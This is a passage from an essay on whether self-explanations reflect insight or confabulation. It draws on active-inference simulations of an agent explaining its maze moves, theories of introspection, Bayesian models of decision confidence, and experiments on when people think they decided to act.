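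During the question and the answer, the agent stays in the centre, but its beliefs about its location repeat its earlier route, from the centre to the cue to the right arm. Parr and Pezzulo did not design the model to do this. It happens because the disconnected maze provides no evidence against these beliefs, while the higher level provides a prior in favour of the moves already made. They compare it to replay in rodents, whose hippocampal cells repeat the sequences in which they fired as the animal moved about. The resemblance is a hint that brains may use similar mechanisms, but it is weak evidence about self-explanation, since rodents do not explain the routes they replay.

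The replay also differs from the original run in what the agent knows. The agent did not know where the reward was when it first set out, but in the replay it is sure of the location from the first step, because the higher level has kept the location and not the earlier uncertainty. The agent's statement that it "did not know" therefore cannot come from the replay.

A later simulation, in Parr and colleagues' 2026 paper on memory, also separates the answer from the replay. It reuses the model but replaces the maze with a walk. A walker reaches a junction where one path leads home and the other is flooded, and can go back to a signpost to check. In one version, the walker could not suppress its current view of the junction while answering. Its replay wrongly put it back at the junction after the signpost, but the beliefs that supplied the words of its answer stayed largely intact.

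### An answer about moves it never made

In another run, Parr and Pezzulo questioned the agent without first putting it through the maze, and gave it two chances to answer. It began with the same beliefs about the maze as an agent about to enter it. It assigned a high probability to having started in the centre, and considered it slightly more likely than not that it had since moved away, because most plausible policies involve moving. The probability it assigned to being in the left or right arm rose with each step, since an agent that enters either arm cannot leave.

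In its first answer, the agent said that it had not known where the reward was, that the reward was on the left, and that it had gone straight there. This conflicts with its own model, in which a move that ends at the reward is evidence that the agent knew where the reward was. The higher level normally keeps the parts of an answer consistent, but here it had no settled beliefs about the moves or the reward with which to do so, and the agent had not yet heard itself say "left" when it said that it had not known.

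By the time the agent gave its second answer, its higher level had incorporated the first. If the agent had not known where the reward was, and the reward was on the left, its guess must have been wrong. The agent now said that it had guessed wrongly, an account that was consistent but entirely false. Parr and Pezzulo compare the run to a disconnection that stops a memory from reaching the stage at which someone asks about it, and to confabulation after brain damage.

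The agent also listens to itself in the normal run. Its confidence that the reward was on the right rises when it says so, although it has seen nothing new. Some invented figures show what goes wrong. Suppose that an agent is 60 per cent sure that the reward was on the right, and says "right" because that is the likelier word. Suppose also that its model expects to hear "right" 95 per cent of the time when the reward is on the right, and 5 per cent of the time when it is on the left. Bayes' rule then raises its confidence to

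(0.95 × 0.6) ÷ (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 0.97

But an agent with that belief would have said "right" wherever the reward was. It chose the word based on its belief and then treated the word as new evidence for that belief, so it counted the same evidence twice.

One of the simulated walkers in the 2026 paper had stored its walk poorly, but it regained a firm, true belief about the way home when it heard itself say "right". Parr and Pezzulo suggest that insight may improve decisions through this effect. Their simulations do not test that, and in the confabulating run, the agent's own words led it to a false belief in the same way.

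The agent's designers also gave it no way to say "I don't know". Parr and Pezzulo justify this by assuming that people generally believe they know why they acted as they did. They propose adding the option, which might stop the agent from inventing explanations, but they expect this to be difficult because people are poor at judging their own performance even on very simple tasks. The confabulating run therefore shows what such an agent does when it has to give a reason, and an agent that could also represent its own ignorance might have declined to give one.

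### Whether the reason depends on the decision

Whether the agent's true answers in the normal run show insight into its decision depends on how it fills the gaps in its sentence. In Parr and Pezzulo's description, when the question concerns the first move and that move was to the cue, the higher level predicts the words "did not know", "explored" and "the cue", a link the designers built into the model. The agent thus computes its reason from the question, its moves and the side the reward was on. It does not use its uncertainty at the time, the habit term or the expected free energy, although these selected the policy.

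This raises the question of what an agent would say if it had visited the cue out of habit. Compare two agents, again with invented figures, each of which can go to the cue first or straight to the right arm. One does not know where the reward is and has no habits. For this agent, going to the cue has an expected free energy 3 units lower than going right. The other agent already knows that the reward is on the right, so for this agent going to the cue costs 1 unit more. But it has a strong habit of starting at the cue, which adds 4 units to the logarithm of that policy's weight. The log-odds in favour of the cue are

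uninformed agent: 0 + 3 = 3

habitual agent: 4 − 1 = 3

Both agents choose the cue with odds of about 20 to 1. If both then go to the right arm, find the reward, and are asked about their first move, both will say they did not know where the reward was and went to the cue to explore. This is true of the uninformed agent, but the habitual agent is wrong about what it knew and why it moved. Parr and Pezzulo did not simulate this case, but the result follows from the link they describe.

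The agent's explanation therefore depends on what it did, not why it did it. The explanation will change if an intervention changes the agent's moves, but not if the intervention only replaces uncertainty with habit as the cause of the same moves. The agent also has no privileged access to its reason. An onlooker who saw the moves, knew where the reward was and had learned which words go with which moves could give the same explanation.

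Even so, the agent's explanations are usually right. In the published runs, the agent visits the cue because it is uncertain, so the visit is a reliable sign of uncertainty. The agent is like the tenant from the first section when she has no useful memory of her decision but has a well-founded view of her own habits. She too will be right most of the time, except when her decision departed from those habits.

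The system does contain the information that would expose the exception. Albarracin and colleagues argue that using an explicit generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs and how they change. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, similarly claims that such agents expose their uncertainty and how they compare alternatives when choosing. Both claims are plausible for a researcher who can inspect the variables. Parr and Pezzulo's agent answers without consulting those variables, so it could not detect the mistake it makes when acting from habit, though a researcher could.

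A different design could correct this by giving the higher level a state for how uncertain the agent was at the start, or for whether habit or expected free energy determined its move. The agent's words could then depend on that state, and the two agents would answer differently. They would still be inferring their reasons, but from evidence that differs between the two cases.

### A higher level that also steers

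The higher level influences the choices made at the lower level as well as explaining them. Each combination of a first and a second move at the higher level predicts a policy at the lower level, and this prediction enters the habit term. If the higher level assigns a high probability to a first move to the cue, the agent becomes more likely to go there. Parr and Pezzulo point out that the explanation at this level therefore also causes the policy it is meant to account for.

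An agent with such a bias resembles a person who forms an intention, carries it out and then reports it. Its account of what it did would draw on a state that helped cause the action, but its account of why could still be false. If the agent went to the cue because of the higher level's expectation, it would still report that it went there to explore.

Parr and Pezzulo caution against reading causes into conditional probabilities, and they apply this caution to their own model. They worry less about sensory data, since they built the model so that hidden states cause the data. They find policies less straightforward, because in the agent's model, fixing a policy by intervention would change where the agent goes but not the words of its explanation. The higher level generates both the policy and the words, so the two are correlated even though the policy doesn't cause the words.

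In the simulation itself, however, the agent moves, observes where it is, passes its conclusions up, and then draws on them to speak, so if it had moved differently, it would also have spoken differently. The agent's model of how its explanation arises is therefore wrong. The same mistake leads it to treat the words it hears itself say as evidence of where the reward was, even though they come from what it already believed.

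Pearl distinguishes questions about association and intervention from questions about what would have happened otherwise. Parr and Pezzulo hold that their model can answer the last kind, because the agent works out what would follow from each policy, including those it never pursues. They also think this ability makes the confabulating run possible, since it lets the agent imagine moves it did not make. But explaining the visit to the cue requires a different counterfactual, about what the agent would have chosen if it had known where the reward was. An agent could work this out by making the decision again with different beliefs, but none of the higher-level states Parr and Pezzulo describe stores the result.

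### How far the data constrain the story

Parr and Pezzulo's claim that insight is constrained confabulation fits their two kinds of run, since the same machinery produced a true explanation when the agent had been through the maze and a false one when it had not. The 2026 simulations cover some intermediate cases by lowering the precision of particular connections in the model.

In one of these, the walker lost information between the walk, the question and the answer. It still replayed part of its route by working out what it *would* do at such a junction. It could not recover the way home like that, and by the time it answered, it had forgotten the question. It said it had not known the way home was on the right, so it had checked by going right. It then inferred that the question had been about its second move, because its answer fitted that move better.

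In another case, the higher level's memory of the walk stayed fairly precise but only weakly influenced the choice of words, and that level received only an imprecise version of the question. The walker replayed its route correctly, but when asked about its first move, it gave a true explanation of its second.

The data can thus constrain one part of an account and leave another unconstrained. The walker that lost information could rebuild some of its route but not the way home, while the walker that answered the wrong question remembered the walk well. The phrase "to a greater or lesser extent" wrongly suggests that better data would gradually turn any confabulation into insight. Better data would help the agent that never entered the maze, but not the habitual agent, which already has an exact record of where it went. More precise evidence about its moves would only make it more confident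 that it had been exploring.

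## What information reaches the self-model, and when it outweighs expectation

Parr and Pezzulo's agent misexplains a habitual move because no information about the habit reaches the level that produces its explanation. They treat self-explanation as the same kind of inference as perception, which is usually accurate despite a similar problem.

Someone who looks for her umbrella in the hallway combines an expectation with a signal. She expects to see it on its hook, but if her son has taken it, different light reaches her eyes and she sees an empty hook. Her perception is an inference, yet it tracks the umbrella because the umbrella affects the light and her brain gives the light more weight than her expectation, unless the hallway is very dark.

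When the same woman asks herself why she chose her flat, her self-model supplies the expectation, but it is much less obvious what information takes the place of the light.

### Interpreting oneself from sensory evidence

On one view, the self-model gets its information through the senses. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, defends the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory. It concerns propositional attitudes, which are states with a content, such as the belief that rents are rising or the decision to move. People work out other people's attitudes from what they say and do and the situation they are in, using a faculty that psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers argues that people learn about their own attitudes only through this same faculty.

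The faculty receives only sensory information that the person is attending to. This includes her inner speech and visual imagery, which nobody else can perceive. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers accepts that people can introspect these, as they can introspect what they see and hear, but denies that they can introspect the attitudes behind them. The tenant may remember thinking the words "finally, some light" as she entered the living room. She could have been delighted, relieved after four dark flats, or rehearsing what to tell her mother. She has privileged access to this evidence about her reasons, but she has to interpret it, as her mother would if she heard the words.

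Carruthers's main example comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour clashes with their views. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write essays supporting one. Some sign a statement saying they do so freely. The experimenter reminds others that they have already agreed to take part, so they feel they have little choice. The two groups argue equally well. Afterwards, only those who felt free report less opposition to the rise, and some may support it.

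Carruthers argues that writing the essay does not itself change subjects' minds, because the change in what they report depends on which questions the experimenter asks. When several questions offer a way to feel better about the essay, subjects use whichever comes first. If the first is about the issue's importance, they call the issue unimportant, although they rated it highly a few weeks earlier. They then report the same opposition as before. On his account, the mindreading faculty registers that they have freely done something bad, which makes them feel bad. They mentally try out possible answers and give one that feels right because it makes the essay seem less bad. If they could also detect their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

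These results are good evidence that people can misreport an attitude even when a direct question should have brought it to mind, but weaker evidence that people never detect their attitudes directly. One commenter on Carruthers's essay pointed out that believers in privileged access can accept that people make many errors, as long as people still judge their own thoughts more accurately than they judge other people's. Settling this requires experiments that put the same questions to outside observers.

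### Detecting states directly

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think people do interpret themselves in this way, but also have a simpler method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposal, the mind stores beliefs in one functional "box" and desires in another. A monitoring mechanism copies a representation from the desire box, adds "I desire that" to the front, and places the result in the belief box. A tenant who wants a cheap flat would therefore come to believe that she wants one without consulting her behaviour or any theory of human psychology.

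Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, objects that this doesn't explain how people recognise what kind of mental state they are in. A state counts as a desire because of what typically causes it and what it tends to bring about, and a simple copying device could not detect those relations. The proposal also doesn't explain how people know how strong a desire is. In Goldman's own account, people attend to a mental state and sort it into a broad category such as belief or happiness, much as they recognise the kinds of things they see. They can also detect some of its properties, such as how confidently they hold a belief. Only the content is copied, because there are too many possible contents to have a category for each.

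Nichols and Stich support their mechanism with evidence that the two methods can fail separately. They argue that autistic people do badly on tests of reasoning about other minds but describe their own states in autobiographies, while people with schizophrenia reason well about mental states but may not recognise their own actions as theirs. Carruthers disagrees, arguing that studies of both conditions favour a single faculty. Autobiographies are also weak evidence of direct detection, because they don't show how their authors learned what they report.

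Carruthers also challenges those who accept both detection and interpretation to explain when people use each. Without a principled answer, a defender could attribute every accurate report to detection and every error to interpretation, whatever the experiments found. In a partial reply, *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) argue that people who confabulate typically have little confidence in what they say, unlike people who seem to be introspecting. If so, Carruthers is wrong to claim that the two cases are "subjectively indistinguishable".

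Carruthers has a reason to expect people to be confident about their own mental states even when they are interpreting themselves. He proposes that the mindreading faculty uses two shortcuts: anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, and anyone who thinks she is not in it is not. When a colleague makes an ambiguous remark, a listener may wonder whether he is sincere. The shortcuts prevent such doubts about her own inner speech, so she accepts her first interpretation without noticing that she is interpreting. Low confidence in confabulated answers would still not refute his theory, because a person who interprets herself from little evidence could be less sure than one who has plenty.

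This dispute matters less for self-explanation than it may seem, because the mechanisms that Nichols, Stich and Goldman describe detect states, not causes. The tenant's monitoring mechanism could detect her desires for low rent and a bright living room, but to explain her choice, she would still have to work out which desire decided it. Goldman's richer mechanism would give her better evidence by also detecting how strong the desires were, but she would be inferring the cause from their strength.

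On Carruthers's theory, explanations can still depend on the process they explain. In a 2011 discussion on the National Humanities Center's website, he told the philosopher Joëlle Proust that cues such as the time spent studying more or less reliably signal the underlying cognitive process. He denied only that these cues are already thoughts about thoughts. A feeling of low confidence, for example, can directly make a person change her approach, but she does not judge that she is unsure until she interprets the feeling. Evans (2009), in *Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory*, agrees with Carruthers and says that all self-explanations are confabulatory, but this does not follow from the theory if a confabulation is an explanation that the process did not constrain.

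An interpreter also has to learn what each cue means, which the commenter on Carruthers's essay saw as a difficulty. A student who thinks the words "fees should not go up" can conclude that she believes them only if she has reason to think her inner sentences usually match her beliefs. To have checked this, she would seem to need some other access to her beliefs. She might instead learn the link from behaviour, since people who say such things tend to sign petitions against higher fees, and so does she. Schwengerer's second hierarchy, which only action corrects, would have to learn this way, so it could not learn to distinguish two motives that always lead to the same actions.

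### Confidence as an inference about one's own decision

In research on confidence, *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives a mathematical model of how a person can combine a private signal with her visible behaviour to judge whether a decision she has just made was correct. In the kind of task it simulates, something moves left or right across a screen and the subject presses a button to indicate the direction.

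Let d be the true direction, with −1 for left and +1 for right. The subject decides using a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, which is d on average and has a standard deviation of σ_act. Her action, a, is "right" (+1) if the sample is above zero and "left" (−1) otherwise. She bases her confidence on a sample X_conf. Her confidence is the probability she assigns to having been right:

z = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

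In the simplest models, X_conf and X_act are the same sample. A subject who worked like this could never conclude that she had made a mistake. If her evidence had favoured "left", she would have pressed "left", so her confidence could never fall below 0.5. Yet people often notice, very soon after pressing a button, that they pressed the wrong one. Evidence that arrives after the decision could explain this. Fleming and Daw describe a more general model that they call second-order, in which the samples are distinct but correlated:

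(X_act, X_conf) ~ N((d, d), Σ)

Here N is a bell-shaped distribution for two quantities at once, and Σ is the matrix

[ σ_act²  ρσ_actσ_conf ]
[ ρσ_actσ_conf  σ_conf² ]

The diagonal entries give the noise in each sample. The others depend on ρ, the correlation between the two samples' errors. If ρ is 1 and both samples are equally noisy, the samples are identical and the model reduces to the simplest one. Fleming and Daw leave open why the samples differ in a real brain. The samples might come from parallel pathways, or the brain might compute confidence from the same activity at a later moment or from an imperfect copy of it.

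To explain the calculation, Fleming and Daw first imagine two people. One watches the screen and presses a button. The other watches the same screen, sees which button the first person pressed, and rates how likely it is that she was right. The rater combines what she saw with what the other person did:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability of the button press if the movement was in direction d. To calculate it, the rater has to infer what evidence the other person probably had, averaging over every value X_act could have taken. Fleming and Daw propose that people evaluate their own decisions by the same computation.

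Some invented figures show how this works. Say that both samples have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A subject presses "right", but her confidence sample is −1, which favours left. From this sample alone, the probability that the movement was to the right is 0.119. But she did press "right", and the chance of that, given her confidence sample, is 0.5 if the movement was to the right and 0.124 if it was to the left. Her confidence is therefore

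z = (0.119 × 0.5) ÷ (0.119 × 0.5 + 0.881 × 0.124) ≈ 0.35

Her own action counted as evidence, raising the probability of "right" from 0.12 to 0.35. Because this is still below 0.5, she concludes that she probably pressed the wrong button. If her confidence sample had been zero, which favours neither direction, she would have been 72 per cent confident in her choice, only because she usually presses the correct button. Fleming and Daw found a confidence of about 0.7 in a simulation of the same situation.

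The action carries more weight when the confidence sample is noisy. It carries less when the two samples are highly correlated, because it then adds little information to the confidence sample. The model therefore predicts that people will distinguish their correct answers from their errors better if they rate their confidence after answering rather than before. It also predicts that their confidence will be lower overall when they rate it afterward.

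In an experiment Siedlecka and colleagues had already run, subjects saw a word and judged whether it solved an anagram they had studied. As predicted, the confidence ratings of subjects who answered first separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings of subjects who answered second. Those who answered first were also less confident, but this difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two further experiments in which information about the action improved people's evaluations, though confidence fell in only one.

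Another experiment that Fleming and Daw describe altered the information about the action directly. Researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, while subjects made a difficult visual judgment. Subjects became less confident in their correct answers when the pulse was incongruent with the action they took, and more confident when it was congruent. The pulses did not change how often subjects were right, which suggests that signals about movement contribute to confidence separately from the evidence behind the decision. Together, these results favour the second-order model, though not conclusively. Kvam and colleagues also found that making a choice affects later confidence, but they attributed the effect to the choice interfering with the evidence that people continue to gather afterwards.

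If Fleming and Daw are right, people can use the same computation to judge themselves and others, as Carruthers holds, while drawing on a private signal from their own decisions. Carruthers denies that people have such a signal for their attitudes. Fleming and Daw's model doesn't settle that disagreement, because it concerns whether a decision was correct, while a self-explanation concerns why the person made it. They extend the idea to values, suggesting that people with limited access to what drove a choice may reasonably treat the choice as evidence of what they like. This would help explain why people often value an object more after choosing it, which psychologists usually attribute to dissonance.

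A good signal for explaining a decision may be a poor one for judging it. In one set of simulations, Fleming and Daw kept performance at about 84 per cent correct and varied the confidence sample. The simulated subject detected most errors when that sample was precise, and none as it became identical to the sample behind the decision. An exact copy of the evidence behind a decision is useless for noticing that the decision was wrong, because it contains the same error. The copy would be ideal for explaining the decision, so a person could have excellent insight into why she chose and still be unable to tell that she had chosen badly.

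### Measuring how well people judge their own decisions

Psychologists distinguish two aspects of a person's confidence ratings. Bias is the tendency to give high or low ratings in general. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings distinguish correct decisions from errors. Someone who reports 80 per cent confidence every time and is right 80 per cent of the time has no overall bias but also no sensitivity, because she gives her errors the same rating as her correct decisions.

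Sensitivity is hard to compare between people because it depends on how well they do the task itself. Task performance is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence for each alternative divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. In the example above, the averages are −1 and +1, so d′ is 2 ÷ σ_act. When σ_act is 1, d′ is 2, which corresponds to 84 per cent correct.

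Maniscalco and Lau measure metacognitive sensitivity on the same scale as d′. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal subject would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as those observed, if she used the same sample for her decision and her confidence. If a person has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1.2, her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal subject with a d′ of 1.2. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that her ratings were as informative as the simplest model allows.

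Ratios above 1 should be impossible on that model, and Maniscalco and Lau suspected they were statistical artefacts. Fleming and Daw report seeing them routinely. In their simulations, the ratio exceeded 1 when the confidence sample was much less noisy than the decision sample, which was also when the simulated subject began to detect errors. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because either a noisy confidence sample or one too closely tied to the decision could cause it.

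Experimenters can calculate meta-d′ because they know which way the stimulus moved. A similar measure for self-explanations would require them to know the real cause of each choice, which they seldom do unless they arranged it themselves.

### When a trace changes the answer

This example, again with invented figures, shows when a signal from the process can change an explanation. A shopper takes a bottle of olive oil from the shelf, either after comparing the bottles or out of habit, and she looks the same in both cases. She compares on 80 per cent of such occasions, so her self-model's priors of 0.8 for comparison and 0.2 for habit are correct. When someone asks why she took that bottle, she gives whichever reason is more probable.

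If no trace of the process reaches her self-model, she is like the tenant with no useful memory. She always answers that she compared the bottles, which is right 80 per cent of the time, but she would give the same answer if she hadn't compared them.

Now let the process leave an internal trace, perhaps a faint sense of having hesitated or not, which indicates the true cause 70 per cent of the time. When the trace indicates habit, Bayes' rule gives

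p(habit | trace) = (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

Habit is now almost twice as probable as before, but comparison is still more probable, so she gives the same answer as she would have without the trace. A trace that is 90 per cent reliable raises the probability of habit to 0.69, as the memory of a second look did for the light in the tenant's case, and her answer changes. The threshold is 80 per cent, because a trace with that reliability is four times as likely to indicate habit if habit was the cause as if comparison was, which exactly cancels the four-to-one prior in favour of comparison.

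If she wants to be accurate, she is right to disregard a trace whose reliability is below the threshold. If she always followed a trace that is 70 per cent reliable, she would be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if she ignored it. A listener who wants to know about this particular purchase might still prefer answers that follow the trace, because they depend on what happened.

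She could avoid this trade-off by also saying how sure she is. With the 70 per cent trace, the probability that she compared the bottles is 0.90 when the trace indicates comparison and 0.63 when it indicates habit. She gives the same reason in both cases, but her confidence in it differs and tracks the process. So information can reach a person's self-model and be lost only because the questioner asked for a single reason. This also somewhat supports Fiala and Nichols's idea that low confidence may distinguish poorly grounded explanations from better ones, provided that people's confidence reflects their evidence.

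Several weak traces can together provide as much evidence as one strong trace, provided they are independent. If two independent traces, each 70 per cent reliable, both indicate habit, the probability of habit rises to 0.58, and her answer changes. If the second trace is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 0.37.

Her answer also depends on how reliable she *thinks* the trace is. A self-model that treats a 90 per cent trace as 70 per cent reliable will never report habit, even though it has enough evidence to do so. In predictive processing terms, it assigns the trace too little precision. Fleming and Daw found that small errors of this kind also affect confidence. When they held the noise in a simulated subject's samples constant and changed only her beliefs about it, she became systematically overconfident or underconfident. Their model leaves open how people learn such beliefs.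 *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) proposes that people are sensitive to the reliability of evidence as well as its strength, which would give them a basis for learning them.

### Causes missing from the self-model

A self-explanation therefore tracks a cause only if the self-model receives a signal from the process that is precise enough, and trusted enough, to outweigh the prior. Even a perfect signal will not produce the right explanation unless the self-model includes the true cause among its hypotheses.

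Suppose the shopper took the bottle because the man in front of her had just taken the same one, but her self-model includes only two possible causes, comparison and habit. The posterior for each cause is proportional to its prior, so copying, which has a prior of zero, keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Her brain will divide all the probability between comparison and habit. If copying leaves a trace much like that of habit, because she hardly hesitates either way, she will say she chose out of habit. Her explanation is wrong, but it still depends on the process that produced her choice, since she would have answered differently if she had compared the bottles.

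Direct detection would also require a suitable category. A mechanism like Goldman's sorts states into categories it already has, so it could not correctly classify an influence that fits none of them. Parr and Pezzulo's agent lacks both the signal and the category when it moves out of habit.

The problem is nearly the same when the self-model includes a cause but gives it a very low probability. If the shopper thinks that she copies strangers in only one of every hundred purchases, she will consider copying the more probable cause only if a trace is more than 99 times as likely under copying as under her other explanations. To have evidence that strong, most people would need to have noticed themselves reaching for the bottle as the man put his in his basket.

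## How timing and memory shape the report

Even if the shopper noticed herself copying the man in front of her, she may have forgotten it by the time someone asks why she chose the bottle. She may still picture the man's hand on it if her husband asks at the shelf, but by dinner she may have only the bottle itself on which to base an explanation.

Before acting, a person can predict what she will do and what will follow. While acting, she receives signals from her muscles and senses. Afterwards, she knows the outcome but may have forgotten much of the rest. Her later explanation can draw on the prediction, the signals and the outcome, and experimenters can separate their effects only by changing one while keeping the others fixed. They have mostly done this with simpler reports, such as when a person moved or whether she had already decided.

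### Forecasts and outcomes in the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and their effects. In Christopher Frith's comparator model, it arises from the brain's predictions of a movement's effects, which the brain uses to check that the movement is going as intended. The psychologist Daniel Wegner held that people infer their agency. As Mazor and colleagues summarise his theory, people feel they willed an action if a matching thought came before it and they see no other cause. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) describes a predictive-processing account in which the feeling builds up during the action, as when a walker on rocky ground keeps correcting her balance.

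Moore and Haggard (2008), in *Awareness of action*, tested whether forecasts or outcomes matter more. They used an illusion called intentional binding. When a voluntary movement produces a tone a moment later, people judge the movement to have happened later than it did, and the tone earlier. They varied how likely a simple hand movement was to produce a tone.

When a tone was likely, the illusion occurred even on trials where no tone sounded. Participants had no tone to work backwards from on those trials, so expecting one must have been enough. When a tone was unlikely, the illusion occurred only if one sounded, so an event after the movement had changed the reported timing. The predictive effect also depended on what participants had recently experienced. Moore and Haggard concluded that people combine prediction and inference. *Bodily Experience in Schizophrenia* reviews work by Voss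 and colleagues, who also found the predictive shift in healthy volunteers when a key press was likely to cause a tone.

Researchers disagree about what the illusion measures. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) attributes it to the presence of an action rather than to motor prediction. *Re-construction of action awareness depends on an internal model of action-outcome timing* (2014) points out that a later tone could shift the experienced time of an action without any high-level inference about who caused what. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, the illusion also occurs when people only seem to be acting voluntarily, and it varies with their tendency to have the experiences that a situation leads them to expect. These are good reasons not to treat binding as a measure of agency, but they matter less for the narrower point that expectations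 and later events can both change the time at which people report having acted.

### When people think they decided

In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to move a finger or wrist whenever they wished and then to say where a dot on a clock had been when they first wanted to move. On average, people reported first wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement, while a build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. The comparison assumes that people can tell when they decided.

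Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, tested that assumption by misleading people about when they had moved. In one experiment, a beep sounded between 5 and 60 milliseconds after the action, as if it marked the movement. The later the beep, the later the participants said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had started the response. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand directly or on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds. They reported deciding 44 milliseconds later when they watched the delayed video.

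The reported time therefore depended on evidence that arrived after the decision, but it shifted by only about 37 per cent of the video delay. If participants combined sources of evidence as the precision formula describes, the video had a weight of about 0.37. The remaining weight would then have gone to other evidence, which could include the feel of the movement and some trace of the decision itself. The title contrasts inferring with perceiving too sharply for this result, since a person who did both would also have shifted her answer by part of the delay.

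Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar, in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions* (2017), repeated the test with a longer delay. They analysed data from 49 psychology students who pressed a space bar while watching a dot circle a clock face. A tone followed immediately on 40 trials and after half a second on another 40, in mixed order. The students then did 20 trials with no tone. They reported the following average decision times, measured from the actual key press:

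| Tone | Reported time of decision |
|---|---|
| None | 24 ms before the press |
| Immediate | 11 ms before the press |
| Half a second late | 28 ms after the press |

The late tone moved the reported decision by 39 milliseconds, or about 8 per cent of the delay. The error shrank with practice. In the first ten late-tone trials, students placed their decisions well after the press, but by the last ten they no longer did. Matute and colleagues infer that people learn how much time to subtract from the time of a consequence to date its cause. A separate group of 56 students, who reported the time of the press itself, began to apply this correction where they did not need it. On the immediate-tone trials, they started out accurate but ended up dating their presses too early.

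Matute and colleagues point out that researchers have no direct measure of when a decision happens, so nobody can check these reports against the true time. The experiments show that later evidence influences the reported time, but not how wrong that time is. A report that places the decision after the movement it was supposed to start is clearly suspect, but one that places it 24 milliseconds before the movement could be even further from the true time.

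Experimenters can also ask earlier, by interrupting people while they are making voluntary movements and asking whether they were just preparing to move. Gavenas (2023) compares studies that do this with studies that use Libet's clock. People's answers to the interruptions are associated with build-ups of activity resembling the readiness potential, but the times they report afterwards do not correlate with it. People who answer at once may be able to use a signal that later fades or that the movement obscures. But an interruption may also prompt people to notice something they would otherwise have ignored. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* rejects the view that the readiness potential causes the movement, because averaging over many trials can produce such a build-up from random fluctuations.

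In a 2025 study, *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, a decoder detected one participant's intention to move from brain activity and triggered electrical stimulation of the muscles, and the resulting action produced a tone. When the researchers switched off the stimulation, so that there was no movement, but still played the tone, the participant placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier. Removing only the tone made no significant difference. The result comes from one person, but it suggests that an action can change when the intention that led to it seems to have occurred.

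### A later event and an earlier choice

If people can be wrong about when they made a decision, they may also think that something that happened before it happened afterward. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) asked participants to guess quickly which of five white circles would turn red. A randomly selected circle turned red after a delay of between 50 milliseconds and one second. Participants then said whether they had chosen that circle, chosen another, or run out of time.

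Honest and accurate reports should have matched the red circle 20 per cent of the time. With delays of about a quarter of a second or less, participants claimed a match more often than that, and the excess disappeared as the delay grew. Participants who were lying to look good would presumably have claimed too many matches at every delay. In a second experiment, participants chose between two circles of different colours, and a third circle then appeared in one of those colours. They again reported too many matches when the third circle appeared quickly.

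Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono (2019), in *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task*, found a similar effect at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, but not at 17. Their participants were also more likely to say they had chosen a circle in time at delays of 167 milliseconds or less.

Participants could produce such a pattern by selectively calling choices finished. Suppose someone does 100 trials with a short delay. She finishes choosing on 60 of them, and 12 of those choices match the red circle by chance. On the other 40 she is only leaning towards a circle, and on 8 of these that circle turns red. If she counts those 8 as finished choices and says she ran out of time on the other 32, she will report 20 matches in 68 choices, or 29 per cent. The red circle would then have affected whether she believed she had finished choosing, but not which circle she chose.

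An experiment by Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, makes this explanation less likely. They showed 25 students two white circles that changed colour at once, one to red and the other to a different colour, so that neither stood out. At the shortest delay, the students said on 38 per cent of trials that they had not had time to choose, so they had many chances to be selective. Yet they did not report choosing the red circle more often at short delays than at long ones. The effect returned when Shen and colleagues briefly flashed bars beside the red circle, but not when they flashed them beside the other circle.

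Shen and colleagues conclude that a sudden change attracts attention while the choice is still in progress and so influences it. They also mention a possibility Bear and Bloom had raised, that after people choose, but before they store the choice in memory, the red circle alters what they store.

These two accounts imply different mistakes. If the red circle influenced the choice itself, a participant is right about which circle she chose but wrong about when she chose it. She could not give its turning red as a reason for her choice, because she believes she had already chosen by then. If the red circle altered her memory, she is wrong about which circle she chose, and any reason she gives would explain a choice she never made.

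It is unclear how far this extends beyond choices made in a fraction of a second. In the Association for Psychological Science press release *Choice May Sometimes Be A Cognitive Illusion*, Bear said the illusion might be a quirk that appears only in the laboratory. The tenant spent days choosing a flat and is unlikely to have confused the order of events by a quarter of a second. If her explanation is wrong, it is most likely because she has forgotten something over those days.

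### Speaking during the task and afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later work, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the best-known account of which thoughts people can report and when. They held that people can directly report only the information they are attending to, which short-term memory keeps for a few seconds. On this account, people cannot directly report anything the brain does without attention.

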